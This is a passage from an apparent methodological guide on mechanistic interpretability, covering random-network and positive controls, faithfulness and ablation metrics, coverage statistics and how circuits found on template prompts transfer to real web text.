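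Comparing the result with simple baselines helps show whether a less interesting explanation would account for it. For example, a rule that picks the name mentioned most often on the page may predict the model's choices just as well as the heads' activity does. For a probe, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the text, not the model's activations.

Another control replaces the trained network with a random one. Its best-known parallel is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the fact that some would pass by chance.

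*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. To check for this, a researcher makes B randomised copies of the network, runs the complete method on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

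With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies the test to three probing experiments, with 100 random copies each. In the first, probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

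The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were randomised. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The share explained fell to about 38% by the last random layer, whereas the trained layers explained slightly more than the word vectors. The trained layers therefore add some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

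The choice of random network matters, because randomising the whole model would have made the word vectors' contribution look like the work of the trained layers. The researcher also has to repeat the search for the finding on each random copy, because an extensive search can turn up an apparent finding in noise. Sparse autoencoders need this control too, because they find apparently interpretable features in random networks, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores don't separate those features from those of trained models.

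These controls guard against a false success, but the researcher also needs a positive control, a case where the test should succeed, to guard against a false failure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found no reliable evidence that Pythia models process common and rare words with different mechanisms. To check that their method could detect such a difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the method detected the difference in all six. The researchers also calculated the smallest effect they could reliably detect in the Pythia models, an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy depending on the model. For the name-copying heads, the simplest positive control is to run the final code on new sentences from the original templates, where the heads should pass.

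### Step 8: reading the failures

The prediction will fail on some passages even if it holds overall. To find out why, the researcher looks at three things she recorded for each passage: whether the heads attend to the earlier mention, how much they add directly to the name's score, and which name has the highest final score.

If the heads don't attend to the earlier mention and the model doesn't favour the name, the mechanism is absent in that passage. Such passages may share a feature, such as a long gap since the name last appeared, that the researcher could use to narrow her claim.

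If the heads attend to the name and raise its score but the model still scores another name higher, the mechanism is present but outweighed. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score even on the templates, which McDougall and colleagues attribute to copy suppression. These opposing heads may be more active on web pages. The claim that the tested heads raise the name's score would still hold, but the researcher could no longer predict the model's output from those heads alone.

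If the model prefers the right name while the heads are inactive, another mechanism has replaced them. If the heads are active but ablating them changes nothing, the conclusion is less clear, because other components may be compensating for the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that this happens across the full range of pretraining text, even when only a single head is removed, and that the compensation is imperfect and noisy. Copy suppression contributes to it. When the heads that copy a name are gone, the suppressing heads have less to suppress and stop lowering the name's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on the indirect object task to copy suppression.

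*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of the difficulty. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either on or off, and the output is on if either component is on. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so A alone, B alone, and both together all look like faithful circuits. But switching A on while the input is off turns the output on, so A does affect it. The patching experiment from step 6 works similarly. If activations from the "Laura" version move the model towards "Laura", the heads affect the output, even if the model can do the task without them.

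A transfer test can also fail because of how the circuit is scored. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a circuit. The strict way keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the loose way keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The loose way raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a researcher scored the templates loosely and the web pages strictly, the finding would appear not to transfer even if the model worked the same way on both.

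Automatic judges can be wrong too. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used five language models to judge whether changing a feature produced a particular emotion in the text. The judges labeled incoherent text as "confusion", so any feature that disrupted the model's writing seemed to cause that emotion. Testing random features reveals the error, because they seem to cause confusion as well.

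### Steps between the template and the web page

Web pages differ from templates in many ways, so a failure on web pages doesn't show which difference caused it. The researcher can narrow down the cause by running the frozen test on inputs that are between the two.

| Inputs | What is new | What a failure that first appears here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates with new names and objects | Vocabulary | The finding depends on particular words |
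| Reworded templates | Word order and sentence structure | The heads rely on a cue in the original wording |
| Passages that a language model writes to order | Length, more people, surrounding events | The heads stop working over longer distances or with more names |
| Sampled web pages | Human authors, quotations, lists, errors, unusual names | Model-written text was too tidy or too uniform |
| Logs of deployed models | Instructions, several speakers, code and tool output | The finding depends on continuous prose |

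The order is only a rough guide. A finding could fail on a reworded template and still hold on most web pages if people rarely use that wording.

Researchers have done some of this work with reworded templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the indirect object circuit on changed prompt formats, and noted that few earlier studies had tested circuits outside the format used to find them. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit on each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They also resampled the test prompts to measure how much scores varied by chance, and recorded a failure only when the shortfall was larger than that.

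Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. Failure in both directions is the strongest sign of two different mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Testing in both directions therefore gives more information than testing only from the templates to real text. After the main test, the researcher can search for name-copying heads on unused web pages and test those heads on the templates.

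Matched pairs of real and synthetic inputs can isolate the cause further. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) used them to check whether a driving system's results on synthetic images predict its results on real ones. The system was a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or person. For each of 500 labelled street images, a generative model produced a synthetic version from the labels, so both images in a pair showed the same scene and had the same correct labels.

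The network's scores on the real and synthetic images had a correlation of about 0.40 overall, and about 0.7 for cars and for pedestrians taken separately. But similar scores can come from different mistakes, so Rosenzweig and colleagues also compared which classes the network confused, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's output whether the input was real. The classifier did well, and on average did better when given only the errors. The synthetic images therefore showed fairly well which scenes were hard, but were a poor guide to how the network would fail on them.

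The researcher can make pairs in the other direction by putting the two names from each web passage into one of her templates. If the heads work on the template but fail on the passage, the names can't be the reason.

### Weaknesses of real data

Real text rarely comes with the labels a test needs. In the example, the name the author wrote next counts as the right answer, but sometimes the other name would have made just as much sense. The researcher can ask people to mark the passages where only one name fits, or she can measure how well the model predicts the text as a whole, which requires no labels. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* takes the second approach and scores a hypothesis by the share of the model's predictive performance that remains after the replacements.

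Labels from another model take little effort to collect but can repeat the tested model's errors. Rosenzweig and colleagues extended their set to 15,000 images with such labels, and the correlation between real and synthetic scores rose slightly, to about 0.46. Most of the labels came from an improved relative of the tested network, so the two may have made some of the same mistakes.

Real data is also confounded. The next person a page mentions is often the one it has mentioned most, the one it mentioned last and the one it is about. A head that responds to any one of these properties would look like a name-copying head on many passages. Editing the passages can separate some of these explanations. For example, replacing a few mentions of Priya with "the baker" makes her name less frequent without changing who the page is about.

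Overlap with the training data matters more for some claims than others. OpenWebText, a replication of GPT-2's training text, suited McDougall and colleagues because their claim was about the head's role on the training distribution. For a claim about new text, overlap is a problem because the model may have memorized a passage and produce the name without copying it from the input. Recent pages reduce this risk but don't remove it, since websites reprint old articles and quotations. The edited passages provide another check. If the model still outputs "Priya" after every mention has been changed to "Laura", it may be producing the name from memorized text.

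User conversations and agent logs are the hardest data to get. The companies that run the models hold most of this data, which contains personal and commercial information. Outside researchers can use conversations that people have agreed to share, but those people may use chatbots differently from everyone else. Because a frozen test has its heads, thresholds and code already fixed, a company could also run it on its own logs and return only the scores. But the researcher would have to rely on the company's sampling and couldn't read the failed conversations to find out what went wrong.

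## How to measure what carries over

After running the frozen test on her 400 web passages, the researcher needs to measure how much of her finding carried over. Suppose that before the test she had also used the templates to find a circuit containing the four name-copying heads and the components that feed into them. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.90 on new template sentences and 0.45 on the web passages. The meaning of these scores depends on how she calculated them and what she compares them with.

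### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

Faithfulness is the fraction of the gap in task score between the fully ablated model and the full model that the circuit closes. The task score in the example is the average logit difference between the right name and another person's. On the web passages, it is 2.4 for the full model, 0.4 for the fully ablated model and 1.3 for the circuit alone, so faithfulness is (1.3 − 0.4) / (2.4 − 0.4) = 0.45. Researchers don't always use this formula. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the circuit in GPT-2 small is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting the ablated model's from either. By that formula, the web score would be 1.3 / 2.4, or 0.54.

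Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though it looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for one in Google's Gemma. A score above 1 can mean that the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two measures, both calculated over many circuit sizes. The "circuit performance ratio" is higher when a circuit does the task well, and the "circuit-model distance" is higher when a circuit departs from the full model in either direction. If heads that suppress repeated names are more active on web pages, a circuit without them might score 1.3 there, because it would pick the right name better than the model does.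 It would then be a poor account of what the model does.

The score also depends on how the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same. Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads using averages. Using activations from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, to a median well over 100% in the version that Miller and colleagues consider closest to the original hypothesis. Other combinations gave scores below 0%.

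These differences arise because each kind of ablation removes different information. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, while replacing it with its average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, in which one connection carried only the positions of the tokens. The network needed that connection under zero ablation, but not when they used activations from another input, which had the same positions. The correct circuit therefore depended on the ablation, even though the network and prompts were the same.

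This matters when comparing templates with web text. In templates like "Anna met Paul at the station. Later, Paul thanked", the names are always in the same places. Activations averaged over such sentences still carry those positions, so the circuit doesn't have to find the names itself. Activations from an unrelated web page don't carry them, so the score could fall on web text even if the heads do exactly what they did on the templates. To avoid this, the researcher has to score the templates again with the replacement method she uses on web pages. The 0.90 in the example comes from that second scoring.

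### Variation between passages

An average faithfulness of 0.45 could mean that the circuit does about half the work in every passage, or that it does nearly all of it in half the passages and none in the rest. Looking at passages one by one seems the obvious way to find out, but the formula behaves badly on single cases. Take two passages, with the fully ablated score set to zero for simplicity:

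| Passage | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| Average of the scores, then the ratio | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two ratios | | | 2.95 |

The circuit's logit difference is off from the model's by 0.4 in both passages. Passage B gets an extreme score only because the model barely prefers either name. Miller and colleagues also found that the order of averaging matters on the indirect object task, where taking the ratio for each prompt first gave substantially higher percentages. Individual prompts varied widely too, with a few scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. They took this as a sign that the circuit often does not match the model on individual prompts, even though it does on average.

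*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* disputes that reading. In its experiments on GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model, the worst scores came from sentences where the full model's own effect was close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller in those sentences, so the extreme scores came from dividing by a number near zero. One sentence's score was off by 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections, and by about 80 with a larger circuit that should have been closer to the model. Small denominators explain the most extreme values well, but a circuit can still fail on sentences where the model has a clear preference. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by reporting the raw gap for each passage next to the full model's score. Near-zero denominators are probably more common on web pages than on templates, because templates are written to make one name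 clearly right.

The problem can affect whole datasets. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits across variants of a task, they found that one model scored almost the same on one variant when fully ablated as when intact. A circuit found on that variant scored 0.57 on it, while a circuit from a different variant scored 2.49. They left that variant out for that model because no shortfall could have been large enough to count.

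### Two transfer ratios

A transfer ratio divides the finding's score on real data by a reference score. If the researcher divides by the score on the templates, she gets 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. For a different reference, she runs the same search on unused web pages and finds a new circuit of the same size, which scores 0.75 on the test passages. Dividing by that gives 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Testing the new circuit on the templates as well completes the comparison:

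| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on templates | Faithfulness on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Web text | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A reader who has seen the template result can use the 0.50 to estimate how much of it to expect on web pages, but not to explain why the rest was lost. Web text may be harder for any circuit of this size, because the model uses more of its components there. The 0.60 allows for that difficulty by comparing the template circuit with the best circuit the search found on web text, using the same passages. The template circuit loses 45 points between templates and web text. Of these, 15 are the gap between its template score and the best score the search found on web text (0.90 to 0.75), and the other 30 are specific to the template circuit (0.75 to 0.45).

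The two ratios can differ widely. If the circuit found on web text had also scored only 0.45, dividing by that score would give 1.00. The template circuit would then be as good as any the search can find, but it would still explain the model's behavior on web pages poorly. If the template score had been only 0.47, dividing by it would give 0.96. Little would be lost in the transfer because the template score was already low.

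In the example, the circuit found on web text does nearly as well on the templates as the templates' own circuit, but the templates' circuit does not transfer to web text. This leaves open whether the model uses one mechanism or two.

Mechanistic Validity's *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer*, part of a website of criteria for judging claims about circuits, measures transfer between tasks by dividing a circuit's score on the target task by the score of a circuit found on the target data. The main weakness of this ratio is that it can be high just because the circuit found on the target data is poor. This happened in an experiment by Rai and colleagues. One of their search methods found a circuit for the box task in a Qwen model that scored only 0.25 on that task, while a circuit found on a mixture of tasks scored 0.62, giving a ratio of about 2.5. To decide which circuits transfer, they subtract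 the scores instead.

The reference score is an estimate, because a search on different web pages would return a somewhat different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search on resampled data, then measuring how much the circuits' connections overlap and how much their errors vary. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a search method that gives overlaps at least as high as the standard method's, and often higher. The researcher can repeat her search on several resamples of the web pages to see how much the 0.75 varies.

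The choice of test passages adds further noise. Rai and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing two random samples with replacement from the same 200 test prompts, scoring the same circuit on both, and recording the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times for each variant and took the 95th percentile of the differences, which ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points across variants, with a median of 5.6. A ratio combines the noise of two scores. If the 0.45 and the 0.75 each had a standard error of 0.03 and the errors were independent, the 95% interval for their ratio of 0.60 would run from about 0.51 to 0.69. The errors are not quite independent because both scores come from the same passages, so it is better to resample the pages and recalculate the ratio each time.

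### Coverage

Coverage is the share of sampled real cases in which the finding holds. In 220 of the 400 passages, ablating the four heads does more damage than ablating any of the 20 random sets, so coverage is 55%. That is far above the roughly 5% expected by chance, but it falls between her thresholds of 40% and 60%, so the result is inconclusive.

If the 400 passages were independent, the standard error would be

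√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.025

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from about 50% to 60%. But she took four passages from each of 100 pages, and passages from one page tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation measures this tendency. At 0, passages from the same page are no more alike than passages from different pages, and at 1, all four always give the same result. With m passages per page and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

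1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four passages and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The interval widens to about 48% to 62%, as if she had only 210 independent passages. This changes what she can conclude, because the wider interval includes the coverage she predicted, which was just above the narrower interval's upper limit of 59.9%.

The formula also shows that adding pages helps more than taking more passages from each page. Taking eight passages from each of the same 100 pages would raise the equivalent number of independent passages from 210 to about 258. Taking four from each of 200 pages, which is also 800 passages in total, would raise it to about 421. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. In practice she would estimate it from her results, or resample whole pages to get the interval directly.

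Coverage doesn't measure how large the effect is in the passages that count, and a stricter or looser rule for counting them would change the figure. It is also easy to confuse with a share of an effect. McDougall and colleagues' 76.9% for copy suppression is a share of the head's effect, not of passages, and a few passages with large effects could produce most of it. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* treats the figure as coverage and describes the remaining 23.1% as cases where some other mechanism operates.

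An overall figure can also hide differences between kinds of page. Suppose the finding holds in 140 of the 200 passages from news sites and 80 of the 200 from forums. Coverage is then 70% on news and 40% on forums, and the overall 55% describes neither. It would also be a bad guide to a third kind of text, such as court judgments. The interval of 48% to 62% doesn't account for a change in the kind of text, only for the variation from sampling other pages from the same mixture.

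### Forecasting the result on a new kind of data

To forecast the result on a new kind of text, the researcher has to treat each kind of text, rather than each passage, as one data point. Suppose she measures the failure rate (1 minus coverage) on 19 kinds of text, and the highest is 70%. If the 19 kinds and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 failure rates was equally likely, the new rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so the probability that it is no higher than the highest of the 19 is at least 95%. She therefore forecasts that the finding will hold in at least 30% of passages of the new kind.

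This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many kinds of text. With five, it is only 5/6, or 83%. It is also an average over repeated draws of all 20 kinds, so if the first 19 happen to be easy, the chance of a worse result on the next one is higher than 5%.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, give a more general method for cases where the finding itself comes from some of the sampled domains. An economist might fit a model to data from one village and use it in another. With data from n domains, the method fits the model on r of them, measures its error on one of the others, and repeats this for every possible choice. If q is the value that a share τ of these errors do not exceed, then

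P(error in a new domain ≤ q) ≥ τ(n − r) / (n + 1)

For r = 1 the result follows from counting. With 19 observed domains and one new domain, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose one domain for fitting and another for testing. The researcher has seen the errors for 19 × 18 = 342 of these pairs, or 90%. If the domains are exchangeable, the error she wants to forecast is equally likely to be any of the 380, so even the largest observed error bounds it with a guaranteed probability of only 90%. The 95% applies when the finding was fixed without using any of the 19 domains, as with heads found on templates. If she had found the heads on news pages and counted news among the 19, she would have to use 90%.

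Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of experimental subjects who had stated the guaranteed sum they considered equal in value to a lottery. Within a group, two general-purpose machine learning methods usually predicted these sums slightly better than economic models of risk did. When they fitted each method on one group and tested it on another, the upper limits of the forecast intervals were roughly twice as high for the machine learning methods as for the economic models, a difference that was not apparent from the good scores on the original data.

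The gap nearly disappeared among 30 groups that had seen almost exactly the same lotteries, and it grew when the methods were tested on lotteries they had not been fitted on. So the machine learning methods carried over well to new people but less well to new lotteries. Moving from templates to web text is like changing the lotteries, since the model stays the same and the inputs change.

Exchangeability fails if the researcher can tell beforehand that the new domain differs from the others. Andrews and colleagues mention as examples trends over time and experiments at sites chosen for characteristics related to the size of the effect. In interpretability, the 19 kinds of text will often be the ones that are free to download, while the new one is a company's agent logs. Nineteen forums run by the same website would be too similar to represent forums in general. Results on 19 templates support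 a forecast only for a twentieth template produced in the same way, not for web pages.

The method can allow for limited differences, where any given dataset is at most Γ times more or less likely to come up as the new domain than as one of the observed ones. The n + 1 in the formula then becomes n + Γ², with the quantile q calculated for the worst case that Γ permits. With 19 domains, one of them used for fitting, and Γ = 2, the guarantee falls from 90% to 78%. The researcher has to choose Γ from what she knows about the domains, because it can't be estimated from the observed ones. For templates and web pages, no finite value is reasonable, since almost no web page could have come from a template.

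### Proposed pass marks

Some proposals set the thresholds for a good score in advance. Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*, a specification last updated in May 2026, requires a circuit to recover at least 0.70 of the behaviour on prompts not used to find it. The effect may shrink by no more than 30% across at least two variants of the prompt, and the effect on the task must be more than three times as large as on a related task. The site also covers the ratio of the circuit's score to that of a circuit found on the target data. It describes a ratio above 80% as a strong shared mechanism, 40% to 80% as partial overlap and below 20% as distinct circuits, but gives no description for ratios between 20% and 40%.

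By these thresholds, the name-copying circuit passes on the templates with a score of 0.90 but fails on web text with 0.45. The 50% loss is also too large, and the ratio of 0.60 counts as partial overlap. But a circuit can pass without being tested on real data, because the prompts and their variants can all be templates. The selectivity threshold is also easier to pass if the researcher picks a less closely related task.

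The specification names no author or institution and doesn't explain how its numbers were derived. It borrows the idea of selectivity from pharmacology, but doesn't show that a ratio of three separates sound claims about circuits from unsound ones. Fixed thresholds also don't account for noise. A circuit that scores 0.60 on one set of prompts may lose 18 points on another and stay within the 30% limit. That drop would be clear evidence of a real loss on Rai and colleagues' addition task, where chance differences were at most about 3 points, but it could be chance on their noisiest variant of the box task.

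Mechanistic Validity itself grades claims in tiers because a continuous score "implies a precision the evidence does not support". The same objection applies to a threshold of 0.70. Such thresholds are conventions, useful mainly for stopping researchers from choosing one after seeing the result. The researcher's 60% and 40% serve the same purpose and are no better justified. She could justify a threshold by how the finding will be used. If an engineer plans to ablate the heads to stop a model from repeating customers' names, the threshold should depend on how many repeated names the engineer can tolerate, and 55% coverage would probably be too low.

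## Circuits found on template prompts

Researchers have rarely tested whether a task circuit matches the model on text that wasn't written for an experiment. More often they test it on altered versions of the template, which keep the template's main conveniences. The best-known tests on ordinary text examine single attention heads rather than whole circuits.

### The indirect object circuit with extra mentions

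Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary to their prompts but ran only the full model on them. In 2024, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested both the full model and the unchanged 26-head circuit on two kinds of prompt, with 200 of each generated from templates. One kind has the sentence "Mary was happy" inserted before the final clause, and the other is a longer version in which Mary appears three times. The table gives the average logit differences in favour of Mary.

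| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model still gives Mary the higher probability, but her lead shrinks with each extra mention. Her share of the two names' combined probability is about 89% at a logit difference of 2.118 and about 77% at 1.227. The performance of the circuit alone hardly changes, so it does much better than the model it is supposed to explain.

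The circuit succeeds here because of the ablation. In the original prompts only John's name occurs twice, so the search kept the connections that carry information from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but not the same connections from other words. When the researchers ran the circuit alone on the new prompts, they replaced everything outside it with averages, including the signal that Mary's name had also occurred twice. The heads could then detect only John's repetition, which pushed the circuit towards Mary every time. One of the heads that steer the name movers away from a repeated name attends about equally to the second mentions of both names in the full model, but more than twice as much to John's as to Mary's in the circuit.

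The researchers then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, and the new ones have 120 and 130. The added connections carry information from the repeated mentions of Mary, which makes the circuit worse at the task but closer to the full model. The circuit's logit difference fell to 77% of the full model's on prompts with two mentions and 78% on prompts with three.

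The paper concludes that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well". This fairly describes the heads, which kept their functions, but not the circuit as first specified. A researcher who predicted from the 0.895 that the circuit would reproduce about nine tenths of the model's preference would have been wrong about both new kinds of prompt. A prediction about faithfulness also needs an upper limit, because 2.586 would pass a test with only a lower one.

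The experiment also helps separate the three rules that give the same answers on the original templates. Since the model favors Mary even when both names occur twice, it cannot be relying only on the rule that picks the name occurring once. It could still be identifying the recipient of the drink or avoiding the last name mentioned, which is John in all these prompts. Word order also matters, as the model did better when Mary was named first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

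Other work from 2024 found similar problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso for evidence that the indirect object circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. It cites both them and Shi and colleagues for evidence that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency (the circuit can do the task alone) and necessity (the model can't do the task without it).

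### When the template changes

Automatic search methods later made it practical to find a separate circuit on every variant of a task. Rai and colleagues did this for their 32 variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit and another 200 to test it, and compared circuits that each kept 5% of the model's connections.

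Each circuit was judged against the target variant's own circuit, with no fixed level of faithfulness required for transfer, so a circuit that fails may fall short by a few points or break down almost completely. The table groups the 136 pairs of variants by task.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
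| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. If each direction counts separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Both figures mostly reflect the box task, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. Circuits for indirect objects did worse than average. Only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, and none of the seven in GPT-2 small did. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence always transferred.

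A template can hide a circuit's dependence on something that has little to do with wording. In the box task, each prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The decline was gradual, and neighbouring positions shared more of their circuits than distant ones. A researcher who asked only about the first object would not have seen this dependence on position.

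*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found a similar pattern for addition in Google's Gemma-2-2b. Sun sorted addition problems into 64 kinds by how many digits each of the two numbers had, from one to eight. For each kind, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much they mattered, then compared the rankings. The problems fell into about five groups, including one in which the first number was longer and one in which the second was. Accuracy also differed between these two groups, sometimes by more than 20%, even though the order of the numbers does not change the sum.

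The number of groups depends on how similar two rankings have to be to count as the same. With a correlation cut-off of 0.6 there are about five groups, but with 0.4 there is only one, which suggests that all the problems rely partly on the same components. The differences in accuracy are better evidence that the model handles the two orders differently, because they don't depend on the cut-off.

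*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a sharper division in subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. The researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences from several templates. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, though circuits within a group overlapped substantially. The circuits for indirect objects and for a number-comparison task also depended on the template, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

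The researchers argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can word the task in endless ways, but their results don't fully support this. The agreement templates formed two groups rather than one per template, so a few circuits might cover many of the possible wordings. The overlaps also don't show that a circuit from one group would fail on sentences from the other. The paper does describe one such failure. When the researchers patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

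The same researchers tried sparse models as a remedy. Training these models forces most weights to zero, and the researchers thought a model with fewer nonzero weights might have to use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing components for many purposes without merging the circuits for one task.

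### Whether different circuits can be one mechanism

Two circuits can contain different connections even though the model uses the same mechanism in both cases. If either of two connections is enough, as with components A and B in the earlier example, a search that removes connections one at a time can drop whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. A small change in the prompts can change which connection is dropped, and therefore which circuit the search finds.

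*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested how word frequency affects the circuits found, varying only how common the words were and keeping the task and prompt format fixed. Each prompt was a meaningless list: five words, a target word, ten distractors, then the first five words again. The model had to output the target. The paper used five word sets, four grouped by frequency and one mixed. It found three circuits per set in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

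Circuits from different bands had different connections, with an average overlap of only 0.366 in Pythia-1.4b, the largest model. But circuits found on separate samples from the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the difference came from repeating the search. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in that model appeared in all three searches on a band. The circuits still performed almost equally well on each other's samples.

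Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on other bands was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than on its own band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

The researchers also copied activations at the last position from one prompt into another, using pairs from the same band and from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time for both kinds of pair. Copying worked best in the later layers, by which point the model may already have found the target. The result therefore shows that those layers handle common and rare words alike, but it is weaker evidence of how the model retrieves the word.

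In the positive control described earlier, which used small models trained to follow two rules, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211. The components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate, though mechanisms in an ordinary language model might be harder to tell apart.

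Overlap figures can also mislead because of how researchers calculate them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers trained to choose the next step in short logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten most connected attention heads in the two models' circuits had an average overlap of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

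Connections had a similar problem. Repeated searches on the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model, random circuits of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Between the two models, groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155. An overlap figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule for ties and a random baseline.

Sheng and Fu also used ablation to test whether a difference between circuits affected accuracy. Some components of the sparse model appeared in its circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in its circuits for the individual rules. Ablating them reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The model therefore relies on these components for combined proofs but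 hardly at all for single-rule proofs, which the overlap between circuits could not have shown on its own.

The five studies of automatically found circuits changed different things and compared circuits in different ways:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | Faithfulness of one variant's circuit on another | 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways |
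| Sun | Number of digits in addition | Rankings of connections by importance | About five groups at one cut-off |
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Template | Connections in circuits for single sentences | Two groups with almost no overlap for agreement |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | How common the words were | Connections, and accuracy on other bands | Different connections, similar accuracy |
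| Sheng and Fu | The network | Attention heads and groups of connections | Head overlap of 0.666 or 0.028, depending on ties |

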